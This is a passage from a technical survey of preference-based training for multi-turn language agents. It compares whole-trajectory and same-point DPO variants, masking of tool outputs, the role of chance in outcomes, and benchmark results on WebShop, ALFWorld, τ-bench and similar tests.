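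Even that comparison is uncertain. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, re-ran ETO with the same base model and got a score of 69.8 on WebShop. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, got 63.0 with somewhat fewer expert runs. These two scores differ by more than ETO's original gain over SFT. But ETO beat the same laboratory's SFT model in both reruns, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

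Performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds but declined after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than SFT alone. Song and colleagues attribute these declines to overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and expert runs.

ETO also depends on a competent starting model, since a model that rarely acts sensibly has little to gain from comparing its own poor runs. Song and colleagues tried ETO on WebShop without expert runs, training the untuned model on pairs of its own better and worse runs. The reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Imitating the model's own best runs raised it to 48.4, and applying ETO after that raised it to 51.2.

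When the chosen runs come from experts, the rejected runs usually come from a different source. In these experiments, the experts were people, GPT-4 and a search program, while the rejected runs came from Llama. DPO can then favour the experts' phrasing as well as their decisions, although SFT beforehand makes the two styles more alike. Drawing both runs from the same model avoids this problem. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LiteCoder-Terminal* with a 4-billion-parameter agent that works at a computer's command line. They ran it twice in each of 602 environments, kept the environments where the two runs passed different shares of the tests, and marked the higher-scoring run as chosen. They report gains over SFT on two harder command-line benchmarks.

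### Near-successes as rejected runs

Jung and colleagues argue that the failures ETO collects are often too poor for an agent to learn much from. In one task, the agent had to buy a machine-washable curtain, 52 by 90 inches, for under $60. In a typical ETO failure, which took four steps and earned a reward of 0.5, the agent clicked an early search result, chose the right size and bought the curtain without checking the price or whether it was washable. In a better failure, which took eight steps, the agent compared products, checked the fabric and price and chose the right size, but still fell short of the full reward, earning 0.75.

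The DPO gradient helps explain why the better failure is more useful. Training on a pair slows down as the margin between its two runs grows. A model can easily widen the margin between an expert run and a careless one by learning superficial differences, and the pair then stops contributing. If the rejected run is nearly right, the model has to change the probabilities of the few choices that made the difference.

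Jung and colleagues obtain such runs by training a second model, which they call a failure agent. It learns with DPO from pairs of failed runs, where the higher-scoring run is the chosen one, so it moves towards runs that almost succeed. The main agent then trains on three kinds of pair: expert runs against its own failures, expert runs against the failure agent's failures, and better failures against worse ones. A small SFT term keeps the chosen runs probable.

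On Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, this raised the average reward from ETO's 65.7 to 72.5 on WebShop, from 58.6 to 65.1 on ScienceWorld and from 58.8 to 69.1 on a test of database queries. On Llama-2-7B, the gains were 3.7 to 6.5 points.

The method changes several things at once, so near-successes may not explain all of the gain. Jung and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation by replacing the failure agent with a second ordinary agent of the same size. This version scored 62.8 on WebShop, against 66.7 for the full method. The SFT term also made little difference, since changing its weight fifty-fold moved the score by less than two points. But on WebShop, near-successes (runs with a reward of about 0.6 or more) made up 25.0% of the failure agent's runs, compared with 22.7% of the runs that ETO collected. Such a small increase can hardly explain the whole gain. The larger number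 of failures and the pairs of two failures probably contributed too. On ScienceWorld, the share of near-successes rose from 5.4% to 14.1%, which fits the near-success explanation better.

Shi and colleagues provide separate evidence that the quality of failures matters. Their agents often produced runs full of repeated actions or meaningless words. When the researchers removed those runs from the rejected side, their method's average reward with Llama-2-7B rose from 66.6 to 70.1 on WebShop and from 61.9 to 72.4 on ScienceWorld.

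Using near-successes requires a better outcome check. A plain success-or-failure label can't distinguish a near-success from a hopeless run, so developers need partial credit to find the near-successes. A lenient check is also more likely to accept an almost correct run than an obviously wrong one, and the pair then contains two failures or none.

### The loss over a trajectory

A run's probability has two sources. The agent chooses each action $y_t$ given the text so far, $x_t$, and the environment then returns an observation $o_t$. For a run with $T$ actions,

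$$P_\pi(\tau \mid x_0) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(y_t \mid x_t)\; \prod_{t=0}^{T-2} P(o_t \mid x_t, y_t).$$

The environment's probabilities $P$ are the same whichever model is acting. When DPO divides the run's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, they cancel. The log-ratio of the run is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its actions, and the loss for a pair is

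$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t} h_\theta(x_t^+, y_t^+) - \sum_{t} h_\theta(x_t^-, y_t^-)\right]\right).$$

The superscripts mark the chosen and rejected runs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* still used this kind of loss in September 2026 to train a model that plans tool use.

If both runs begin with the same actions and observations, that shared opening contributes the same amount to each sum and cancels. Training therefore acts only on what happens after the runs diverge. An action that appears in both runs after that point does not cancel exactly, because the text before it differs.

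In practice, the developer has to exclude observations from the loss explicitly. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a transcript, including the tokens of a web page that it only read. If the developer passes the whole transcript to ordinary DPO as one long response, the loss includes the probabilities the model assigns to tool outputs. As in SFT, masking the observation tokens removes them from the loss but keeps them in the context. The model still reads the tool result before choosing its next action, but training neither rewards nor penalises it for predicting that result.

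Suppose the actions have a total log-ratio of +1 in the chosen run and −1 in the rejected run, with $\beta = 0.1$. The margin is 0.2, and the factor that scales the training step, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, is 0.45. Now suppose the developer includes the tool results in the log-ratios. Training has made the pages in the chosen run more predictable, which adds 15 to its log-ratio, and the pages in the rejected run less predictable, which subtracts 15. The margin becomes 3.2 and the factor falls to 0.04, so training on this pair nearly stops even though the agent's decisions have barely changed.

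Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, measured the effect on agents that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading its output. For each problem they sampled 30 runs, checked the final answers and paired a random correct run with a random incorrect one. They removed correct runs in which the last piece of code had failed, since the agent had probably memorised the answer. They did this for three rounds, with new problems each time. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and then on MATH (harder problems). M-DPO (multi-turn DPO) is their name for the masked version.

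| Starting model | SFT | Successes only | DPO without masking | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. One reason, according to Xiong and colleagues, is that badly written code can return long, garbled error messages, and training a model to predict them harms its reasoning. The table also repeats Song and colleagues' finding that training on pairs works better than training on successes alone, this time with both runs drawn from the same family of models.

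Training made correct runs more frequent but did not enable the models to solve many new problems. When Xiong and colleagues gave each model more than 16 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct, the trained models did about as well as the SFT model.

Online reinforcement learning treats tool results the same way. *A²TGPO* (2026), a method for training agents over many turns, masks observation tokens out of its loss, and *T2SPO* (2026) uses observations only as context for the agent's next action.

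### The part of the outcome that comes from chance

The masked loss is the DPO loss with the probability of an answer replaced by the probability of a run. Xiong and colleagues found that training with it leads to the best agent only if the tools' outputs are deterministic.

Their derivation starts from the same objective as single-answer DPO, except that the penalty for moving away from the reference model now applies at every step:

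$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau) - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\big]\right].$$

Let $V(x_t)$ be the value of a point in the run: the expected outcome if the best model continues from there, minus the penalties it will still incur. Let $Q(x_t, y_t)$ be the value of taking action $y_t$ at that point. For the last action, $Q$ is simply the outcome $R(\tau)$. For any earlier action, it is the average value of the next point over everything the environment might return:

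$$Q(x_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, y_t\big].$$

Working backwards from the last action, each step becomes a single-answer problem with $Q$ as the reward. The solution is therefore the one from ordinary DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x_t) = \frac{1}{Z(x_t)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_t)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(x_t,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(x_t) = \beta \log Z(x_t).$$

Taking logs gives a useful reading of the log-ratio. With $h^*$ for the log-ratio of the best model,

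$$\beta\, h^*(x_t, y_t) = Q(x_t, y_t) - V(x_t).$$

An action that improves the agent's prospects has a positive log-ratio, and one that harms them has a negative log-ratio. Adding these equations over the whole run and rearranging gives

$$R(\tau) = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} h^*(x_t, y_t)}_{\text{decisions}} + \underbrace{V(x_0)}_{\text{starting value}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\Big(V(x_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, y_t\big]\Big)}_{\text{chance}}.$$

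The starting value measures how promising the task was before the agent did anything. Both runs in a pair start from the same task, so this value cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other. Each part of the chance term is the value of the state the agent reached minus the value it could expect when it acted. If the text so far and the agent's action fully determine the environment's response, every part is zero. The difference between the two outcomes then equals $\beta$ times the difference between the runs' summed log-ratios, and M-DPO is the right loss.

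A Python interpreter usually gives the same output for the same code, and simple database lookups are similarly predictable. But a search engine's results may vary, and the simulated customer in τ-bench may answer the same question differently each time. Xiong and colleagues state that when observations are random, their loss is biased and can't lead to the best agent.

Outside work on language models, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) make a similar split in *Skill or Luck?*. They divide the reward of any sequence of decisions into an average starting value, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of the environment's randomness. In their example, two people each pick lottery numbers and only one wins, though both choices had the same expected reward. Their luck term has the same form as the chance term above.

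### A search that works half the time

Suppose an agent has to look up a fact, and its query returns a useful page half the time. When the page is useful, the agent reads off the answer and the run succeeds; otherwise it reports that it found nothing and the run fails. Suppose also that no other action would do better, so the best model is the reference model and every log-ratio should be zero.

The task is worth 0.5 at the start. A useful page raises the value to 1 and a useless page lowers it to 0, while the expected value after sending the query was 0.5. The two outcomes therefore break down as follows:

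| | Decisions | Starting value | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful page | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Useless page | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The agent followed the same policy in both runs, but the labels differ, so the runs make a valid preference pair. M-DPO has no term for chance, so training treats the whole difference in outcome as a result of the agent's actions. The query cancels because both runs contain it after the same text, leaving the answer in one run and the report of finding nothing in the other. Training makes the answer more probable after a useful page, which is harmless, but it also makes the honest report less probable after a useless page. That probability has to move to other responses, which might include guesses.

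More data only partly solves this. Suppose an agent uses two queries equally often, and query A finds a useful page 60% of the time while query B does so 40% of the time. If developers pair successes with failures at random, 36% of pairs favour A, 16% favour B and the other 48% contain the same query twice. Luck therefore weakens the training signal in favour of A but doesn't reverse it. However, the actions that follow a useless page appear almost entirely in rejected runs, whichever query came first, so training wrongly penalises them no matter how many pairs developers collect.

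*RTPO* (2026) makes the same argument about online reinforcement learning. Runs of the same task reach very different situations after a few turns, so differences in final reward reflect the situation the agent was already in and later luck, as well as the quality of its action.

One correction is to estimate the chance terms and add them to the loss. With $C(\tau)$ for the chance term of a run, the margin becomes

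$$\beta\left[\sum_t h_\theta(x_t^+, y_t^+) - \sum_t h_\theta(x_t^-, y_t^-)\right] + C(\tau^+) - C(\tau^-).$$

In the search example, the correction adds 1 to the margin, which reduces the initial training factor from 0.5 to 0.27. The factor stays above zero because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse of two outcomes that differ by 1 still wins 27% of the time.

Estimating $C$ requires training a second network to predict the value of each point in a run. Xiong and colleagues leave this to future work and note that it would blur the line between direct preference learning and reinforcement learning. PPO already has such a network, so its estimate of how good an action was can vary from turn to turn. Pan and Schölkopf estimated luck by also learning a model of how the environment behaves, but tested this on simplified Atari games, which have far fewer possible next states than there are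 web pages.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to remove some of the randomness by storing search results, so that the same query always returns the same page. In the example, all runs would then succeed or all would fail, so the misleading pair would never arise. But the agent would learn from only one sample of the search engine's behaviour and might come to rely on that sample's quirks.

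*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) argues for comparing whole runs rather than judging each action separately, even though chance can affect how a run turns out. A chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but if it lacks information it may do better to ask for details first. A rater who sees only that turn can't tell whether asking was worthwhile, because this depends on the user's reply and on what the chatbot does with it. Lang and colleagues compare complete conversations and use learned values to assign credit within them. In a simulated lesson, with one model teaching another, their agents did better than agents trained turn by turn. But their method needs online reinforcement learning, so it lacks the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

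### Learning from single runs

Outcome labels belong to individual runs, and pairing them discards every task where all runs had the same result. Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) is a relative of DPO that learns from single examples marked good or bad. Xiong and colleagues adapted it to many turns and called the result M-KTO. In simplified form, with equal weight on successes and failures, the loss for one run is

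$$1 - \sigma\left(\pm\,\beta\left[\sum_t h_\theta(x_t, y_t) - z_0\right]\right),$$

with a plus sign for a success and a minus sign for a failure. The baseline $z_0$ is the average divergence of the trained model from the reference model over whole runs. Training raises the log-ratio of a successful run above this baseline and lowers that of a failed run below it.

M-KTO scored within two points of M-DPO on every model and benchmark in Xiong and colleagues' tests, and slightly above it once. The tests used one correct and one incorrect run per problem, so they don't show how well M-KTO works on tasks that yield no pairs. It may work less well on those tasks, because the starting value no longer cancels without a second run at the same task. A success at a task the agent solves 95% of the time then counts as much as a success at one it solves 5% of the time, though the rare success is more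 informative about what the agent did differently.

### Giving more weight to early steps

Shi and colleagues take another route with Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), the method that Peng and colleagues used for their command-line agent. Ordinary DPO penalises a model for choosing different actions from the reference model at each point. DMPO instead penalises it for spending its time differently. The measure of how an agent spends its time is the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of steps at which the agent is in situation $x$ and takes action $y$:

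$$d^\pi(x,y) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, P(x_t = x,\, y_t = y \mid \pi).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Shi and colleagues borrow the penalty on occupancy from research on imitation learning, where small mistakes lead an agent into situations that its examples don't cover, and it then makes more mistakes. The penalty favours actions that bring the agent back to familiar situations.

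With this penalty, the best model satisfies

$$d^{\pi^*}(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x,y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for a single step. Here $Z$ is one constant for all situations. When the rewards of a run are added up, $\beta \log Z$ appears at every step, so a longer run contains more of it and the constant still doesn't cancel between runs of different lengths. Shi and colleagues fix this by dividing each run's total by the sum of its discount weights, $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$. Each side then contains exactly one $\beta \log Z$, and the two cancel.

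The environment's probabilities cancel as before. The final loss has the form of M-DPO with a weight on each action's log-ratio:

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

Early actions weigh more because how often an agent reaches a given step depends on every action before it. The first action therefore enters the calculation at every step, and the last action only once. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first action counts. In a five-step run with $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, they become 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so no choice of $\gamma$ gives equal weights.

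Xiong and colleagues and Shi and colleagues give different accounts of what goes wrong when DPO is applied over many turns. According to Shi and colleagues, the problem is that the usual objective has a separate constant $Z(x_t)$ for each situation, so two runs that visit different situations have different constants. In Xiong and colleagues' derivation, those constants are the values $V(x_t)$, and each one cancels against the expected value from the step before, leaving only the starting value and any difference due to chance. If tools behave deterministically, the usual objective therefore needs no repair, even for runs of unequal length. Peng and colleagues justify using DMPO by calling standard DPO mathematically suboptimal over many turns, but this objection is weak for their agent because most commands give the same output when repeated from the same state.

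DMPO doesn't solve the problem of luck either. In the search example, its formula at $\beta = 0.1$ requires the agent to finish with a useful page about 22,000 times as often as with a useless one. The agent can't choose which page comes back, so the real ratio stays at one to one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a more general form of this difficulty. Each situation contains the whole history of the run, so the frequency of every step depends on the frequency of the steps before it, and an agent may be unable to match the ideal occupancy at all of them. They conclude that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in changing environments, and describe DMPO as a good approximation that is exact in many cases.

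DMPO's measured advantage is small. With the noisy failures, it beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models, mostly by less than 2 points out of 100. It lost by 4 points with Llama-2 on the familiar ALFWorld tasks. With clean failures, it scored 70.1 against ETO's 69.8 on WebShop, 72.4 against 68.5 on ScienceWorld and 61.7 against 61.1 on ScienceWorld's new variations. Only the 3.9-point lead on ScienceWorld is clearly larger than the variation between training runs.

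### Long runs

The evidence for DMPO is stronger when failed runs are long. Shi and colleagues divided their noisy failures on ScienceWorld into three groups by length and trained on the same number of pairs from each. DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's stayed much steadier.

The summed log-ratio in M-DPO helps explain this. Suppose a failed run has 50 actions, many of them repetitions, and training lowers the log-ratio of each by 0.2. The total is −10, which gives a margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ even if the chosen run is no more probable than before. The same change to a 10-action failure gives a margin of only 0.2. With long failures, training can reduce the loss by making many actions slightly less likely, so it relies less on learning what the successful run did right.

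DMPO limits this effect because its weights add up to less than $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a run of any length. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they add up to 4.6 for a 10-step run and 9.7 for a 50-step run, so the longer run counts about twice as much, compared with five times in a plain sum. But long noisy runs are probably also the most repetitive, so Shi and colleagues' test does not separate the effect of length from that of quality.

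The best value of $\gamma$ was smaller for noisy failures than for clean ones, which fits both explanations. A small $\gamma$ mostly ignores the later steps of a trajectory. In noisy failures, the agent is stuck repeating itself during those steps, but in clean failures they contain decisions worth learning from.

Giving early actions more weight is a poor choice when the mistake comes late. In the hair-treatment task, the failed run had three actions, and the mistake was the last one, buying without selecting the option. At $\gamma = 0.9$, DMPO would give that action a weight of 0.3, against 1 for the sensible search at the start. Song and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ETO, which treats a failed run as wrong from its first action even if the mistake came partway through. They suggest finding the first bad action and training from there, but most environments don't show where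 a run went wrong.

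## Comparing decisions made from the same point

Suppose an agent fails after thirty steps, and its only serious mistake was to cancel the wrong booking at step 19. Training on a whole-trajectory pair in which this run is the rejected one lowers the probability of all thirty actions, except any opening actions that the two runs share. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a success or failure.

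Successful runs have the same problem in reverse. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld that had to put a tomato on a microwave. It picked up the tomato and called a ready-made routine for heating objects, which the task didn't require. It then put the tomato on a countertop, called the heating routine twice more with nothing in its hands, picked the tomato up, heated it again and finished after 18 steps, when about six would have been enough. If this run becomes the chosen side of a pair, training makes all of the unnecessary steps more probable.

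Some of these errors average out with enough pairs. If a harmless action appears equally often in successes and failures, training raises its probability as often as it lowers it. But long histories rarely repeat, and agent datasets are often small, so there is little to average over.

The remedy is to hold the history fixed. The developer picks one moment in a run, has an agent try two different next actions from that moment, and lets each attempt run to its end. If one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the two actions form a same-point pair. Events before that moment cannot explain the difference in outcome, although luck after it (the chance term from the previous section) still can.

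The loss can then cover only the two actions at the fork, which makes it ordinary single-answer DPO with the history as the prompt. The continuations determine which action is labelled as chosen but are not part of the loss, so the responses contain no tool results to mask and a long failure gets no extra weight.

### Branches of a search tree

Some datasets already contain forks. ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use more than 16,000 real web services, includes example runs that ChatGPT produced by depth-first search. ChatGPT follows one path of calls at a time. If it decides that it can't proceed, it returns to an earlier point, where a prompt lists the options already explored and asks for a different one. The search ends when a path reaches an answer. ToolBench's own model was trained on the successful paths only.

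Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, turned the abandoned branches into rejected actions. In their example, the search tries two opening calls that fail and then a third that works. At the next step, its first call fails and its second leads to the answer. This tree yields three pairs. In two of them, the third opening call is preferred to one of the failed opening calls, and in the other, the working call at the second step is preferred to the failed one. Chen and colleagues argue that pairing the whole successful path with each failed path instead might only teach a model to tell right final answers from wrong ones, and that it fits poorly with an agent that chooses one call at a time.

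TP-LLaMA is a Llama-2-7B model that was trained, after SFT, on 8,202 of the 69,393 preference pairs extracted. It passed 65% of test tasks on average, against 53% for SFT alone, and needed 23 steps per task instead of 32. However, a run passed if it ended with a final answer that contained no phrase such as "sorry". When ChatGPT compared each model's solutions with its own, TP-LLaMA won 65% of comparisons and the SFT model won 61%. The preference training clearly made the model more likely to reach an answer, but there is weaker evidence that it improved the answers.

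Search trees provide preference pairs with little extra effort, but the search method affects the labels. Depth-first search stops at the first answer, so the chosen action at each fork is always the last one ChatGPT tried, and the rejected actions are those it tried earlier. The rejected actions are also ChatGPT's mistakes, which a Llama model might never make. Agent Q, covered in a later section, also takes its preferences from a tree search.

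### Restoring a saved state

If the environment is a program, developers can save its exact state before a decision, then reload it and try something else. *Davinci-Tool*, from October 2026, does this with the model it is about to train, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder that has already been through SFT on 30,395 successful runs. The tasks come from synthetic environments, each with a program that checks every requirement of the task.

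The model first attempts a task greedily, always picking the most probable next token. This run is called the trunk. Before each decision, the system saves the environment's state and the conversation so far, and it keeps up to ten of these points as forks. At each fork, it restores the saved state and samples two alternative actions from the same model at temperature 1, which allows less probable choices. Each alternative continues greedily until the run ends. The trunk already provides the outcome of the original action, so a task needs at most 21 complete runs, one for the trunk and two for each of the ten forks.

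A run succeeds only if it meets every requirement. When one action at a fork leads to success and another to failure, the system keeps the pair, with at most one pair per fork. It merges actions that differ only in incidental details such as temporary identifiers. Forks occur only along the trunk, so the number of runs doesn't multiply as it would in a full tree search.

This produced 1,150 pairs. The history before a fork averages about 3,340 tokens and each action about 70, usually a single tool call. The loss covers only the tokens in the two actions. Training made one pass over the pairs. The table shows percentage scores on three benchmarks: τ²-bench (the successor to the airline and shop test), the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and MCP-Atlas, which uses tools from many different servers.

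| Test | Original model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, shop | 68.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| τ²-bench, telecoms | 36.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| BFCL, standard | 43.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| BFCL, long context | 36.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| BFCL, missing function | 17.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| BFCL, missing parameter | 25.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

DPO raised the benchmark averages by 3.1 points on τ²-bench, 2.2 on BFCL and 3.4 on MCP-Atlas. SFT produced most of the improvement, but the DPO gains are good for so few pairs. They amount to about seven more shop tasks out of 114 and three more MCP-Atlas tasks out of 89.

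Almost all of the BFCL gain came from the missing-parameter tasks, where the user leaves out a detail that a tool call needs. The score on these tasks rose by 8.0 points, or about 16 tasks out of 200. The score on the missing-function tasks, where the tool that the agent needs is unavailable, fell by 1.5 points, but this is only about three tasks and may be noise. A missing parameter suits this kind of training because the agent either guesses or asks, and the rest of the run depends on that choice. However, the results compare DPO with SFT alone, so they don't show how whole-trajectory pairs from the same tasks would have performed.

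### Forcing one particular choice

Developers can also fork a run to study a single recurring decision, such as whether an agent should use a skill, which is a package of instructions or actions that it can load on demand. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen and colleagues ran 513 tasks with and without access to skills. Access turned failure into success in 13.5% of cases and success into failure in 8.4%, and had no clear effect in the rest. The harmful skills were about as relevant to their tasks as the helpful ones. In one task, a user wanted to buy 100 shares at $150 each. A skill for placing stock orders led the agent to look up the live price of $227.16 and order at that price instead, and the order failed because the account didn't have enough money.

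Their method, SelSkill, looks for points where the model's next token is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. At each point, a temporary prompt makes the agent use the skill in some continuations and skip it in others. Chen and colleagues remove the prompt before training, so both continuations in a pair have the same ordinary history. If only one continuation succeeds, it is preferred. If both succeed, the shorter one is preferred, and if both fail, the pair is discarded.

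The rule for two successes makes the labels measure efficiency as well as outcome, and it helps explain why 76% of the pairs favoured skipping the skill. Without it, the method would get no signal from the many cases where a skill is merely unnecessary, such as heating the tomato.

Chen and colleagues trained on pairs covering the agent's first three turns after the fork, mixed with whole-trajectory pairs. The table shows one round of training on ALFWorld with an 8-billion-parameter model. A valid call is one that runs without an error.

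| Training pairs | Tasks solved | Skill calls per run | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 2.55 | 70.9% |
| Whole trajectories only | 75.0% | 1.30 | 75.4% |
| Forks at uncertain points only | 70.3% | 1.77 | 81.0% |
| Forks at skill calls only | 80.5% | 4.29 | 41.7% |
| Whole trajectories and uncertain points | 82.8% | 0.66 | 94.1% |

Same-point pairs did not work well alone. Forks at uncertain points reduced the success rate, and forks at skill calls raised it but left the agent making more than four calls per run, most of them invalid. Whole-trajectory pairs alone did not improve the success rate, so the benefit came from combining the two types. One plausible reason is that the forks teach a narrow choice, while the complete runs keep the rest of the agent's behaviour from degrading.

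The trained agent used fewer skills on ALFWorld but more on BFCL (1.01 per run, up from 0.73), where its success rate rose from 18.5% to 24.2%. It therefore learned something more specific than avoiding skills. Chen and colleagues also found that the token with the largest gradient in each pair was usually close to the skill call for same-point pairs but could be almost anywhere for whole-trajectory pairs.

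The choice of fork points affected the amount of sampling needed more than it affected performance. With equal numbers of pairs, forking at every skill call gave the same success rate as forking at uncertain points but took about three times as much sampling, because both branches of most forks at skill calls had the same outcome. Random forks scored 80.5%.

### Groups of actions

A single action can be too small a unit to compare. Taking an apple out of a fridge means walking to the fridge, opening it and picking up the apple, and none of these actions is useful without the others. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) add that estimates for single steps are noisy when developers can run only a few continuations from each. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), therefore also trains on pairs of action groups, which are longer than a step and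 shorter than a run.

HPL starts from expert runs by GPT-4o and divides each one into groups of actions. The best-performing version uses GPT-4o to split the run into subtasks such as finding an object or operating an appliance. Simpler versions split the run into equal parts or cut it wherever the model's uncertainty is high. For each expert group, the model under training (after SFT) starts from the same history and produces a group with the same number of actions. HPL estimates each group's value by having that model finish the task five times from the end of the group and averaging the rewards. Training begins with pairs of short groups whose values differ widely and gradually adds longer groups and pairs with closer values. The final loss combines terms for group pairs, whole-trajectory pairs, step pairs and imitation of the experts.

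Gao and colleagues compared HPL with ETO, the whole-trajectory method from the previous section, and with IPR, an earlier method based on step pairs. The scores are averages over ALFWorld, WebShop and a test of database queries.

| Method | 1.5-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO (whole trajectories) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR (steps) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL (all three levels) | 59.4 | 67.3 |

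Moving from whole trajectories to steps changed the result by less than the variation between training runs. This counts against the idea that forking a run is enough to solve credit assignment. But each step pair here compared the expert's continuation with the model's, and the loss covered everything after the fork. Unlike the pairs in *Davinci-Tool*, these pairs therefore spread the credit over many actions again and mix differences in style with differences in judgement.

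HPL's advantage also has more than one source. In a separate comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower without the gradual ordering of the data, a drop of more than half its lead over IPR. Removing the group pairs hurt performance more than removing either of the other kinds of pair, so the groups do seem to matter.

The theoretical argument for groups is less convincing. Gao and colleagues prove that groups of a suitable length reduce variance while adding at most a small bias $\epsilon$, where the length is

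$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil.$$

Their tasks give one reward at the end, and they model this with a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.1$, a maximum reward $R_{\max}$ of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives groups of 528 actions. The result covers only groups shorter than the run, but expert runs in ALFWorld take about ten turns.

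### Starting from expert actions

All of these methods need an environment that can finish a run from the fork. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the expert was right. At each step of an expert run, it takes the expert's action as the chosen one and has the model in training propose four possible next actions. It removes any that match the expert's (the same tool with the same arguments) and takes the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. The method executes nothing in the environment and uses no program to check outcomes.

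This gives the model feedback on mistakes that it is currently likely to make. A training step takes only 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, a common online reinforcement learning algorithm. On the shop tasks of τ-bench, a 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 21.7% after SFT to 41.4%, about level with GRPO's 40.0%. ETO scored 20.9%, and its results varied widely between training runs.

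Some of the method's gains on other benchmarks come from rewriting the training data. Chen and Yuille also rewrite each training example in several formats, so that the model learns the decision and not the way a particular system writes it down. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, this rewriting with plain SFT raised the same model's score from 78.5% to 92.2%, and the preference pairs added only 1.9 points. But on τ-bench, rewriting gave a score of only 23.8%, so the pairs account for most of the gain there. The method also needs SFT first. In a separate test without it, the smaller models scored zero because they stopped producing actions in a valid format.

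Agentic-DPO treats any departure from the expert as a mistake. If the expert searches for flights before looking up the customer's booking and the model looks up the booking first, the model's action is marked as rejected, even if both orders work equally well. Comparing outcomes would remove this pair, since both runs would succeed. The expert may also be wrong at some steps of a run that ended well. Since every pair starts from a point in an expert run, the model never practises recovering from situations that only its own mistakes would lead to. Chen and Yuille acknowledge this last limit and recommend the method where expert runs cover the important decisions.

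### When several actions succeed

An agent shopping for a laptop charger could go to a brand's page, filter search results by price or compare several products. All three routes may work, but a model that has learned only one will fail if that route is blocked. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, from September 2026, argues that ordinary preference pairs push models towards learning only one route.

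Suppose actions A and B both succeed from some point and C fails. Training on a pair with A preferred to C raises A's probability relative to C, but also relative to B, though nothing in the data suggests that B is worse. Pairs with B preferred to C have the opposite effect on the ratio of A to B. But no pair compares A with B directly, so nothing fixes that ratio, and whichever action appears in more pairs tends to gain probability relative to the other. Any new round of data from the model will then contain more of that action.

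Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) changes both the data and the loss. To collect data, it takes a successful run and picks up to five points spread along it. At each point, it restores the state and asks a large expert model for up to three alternative actions. The expert then finishes the run from each action, and DDO labels the action by the outcome. Each point then has a set of actions, some successful and some not.

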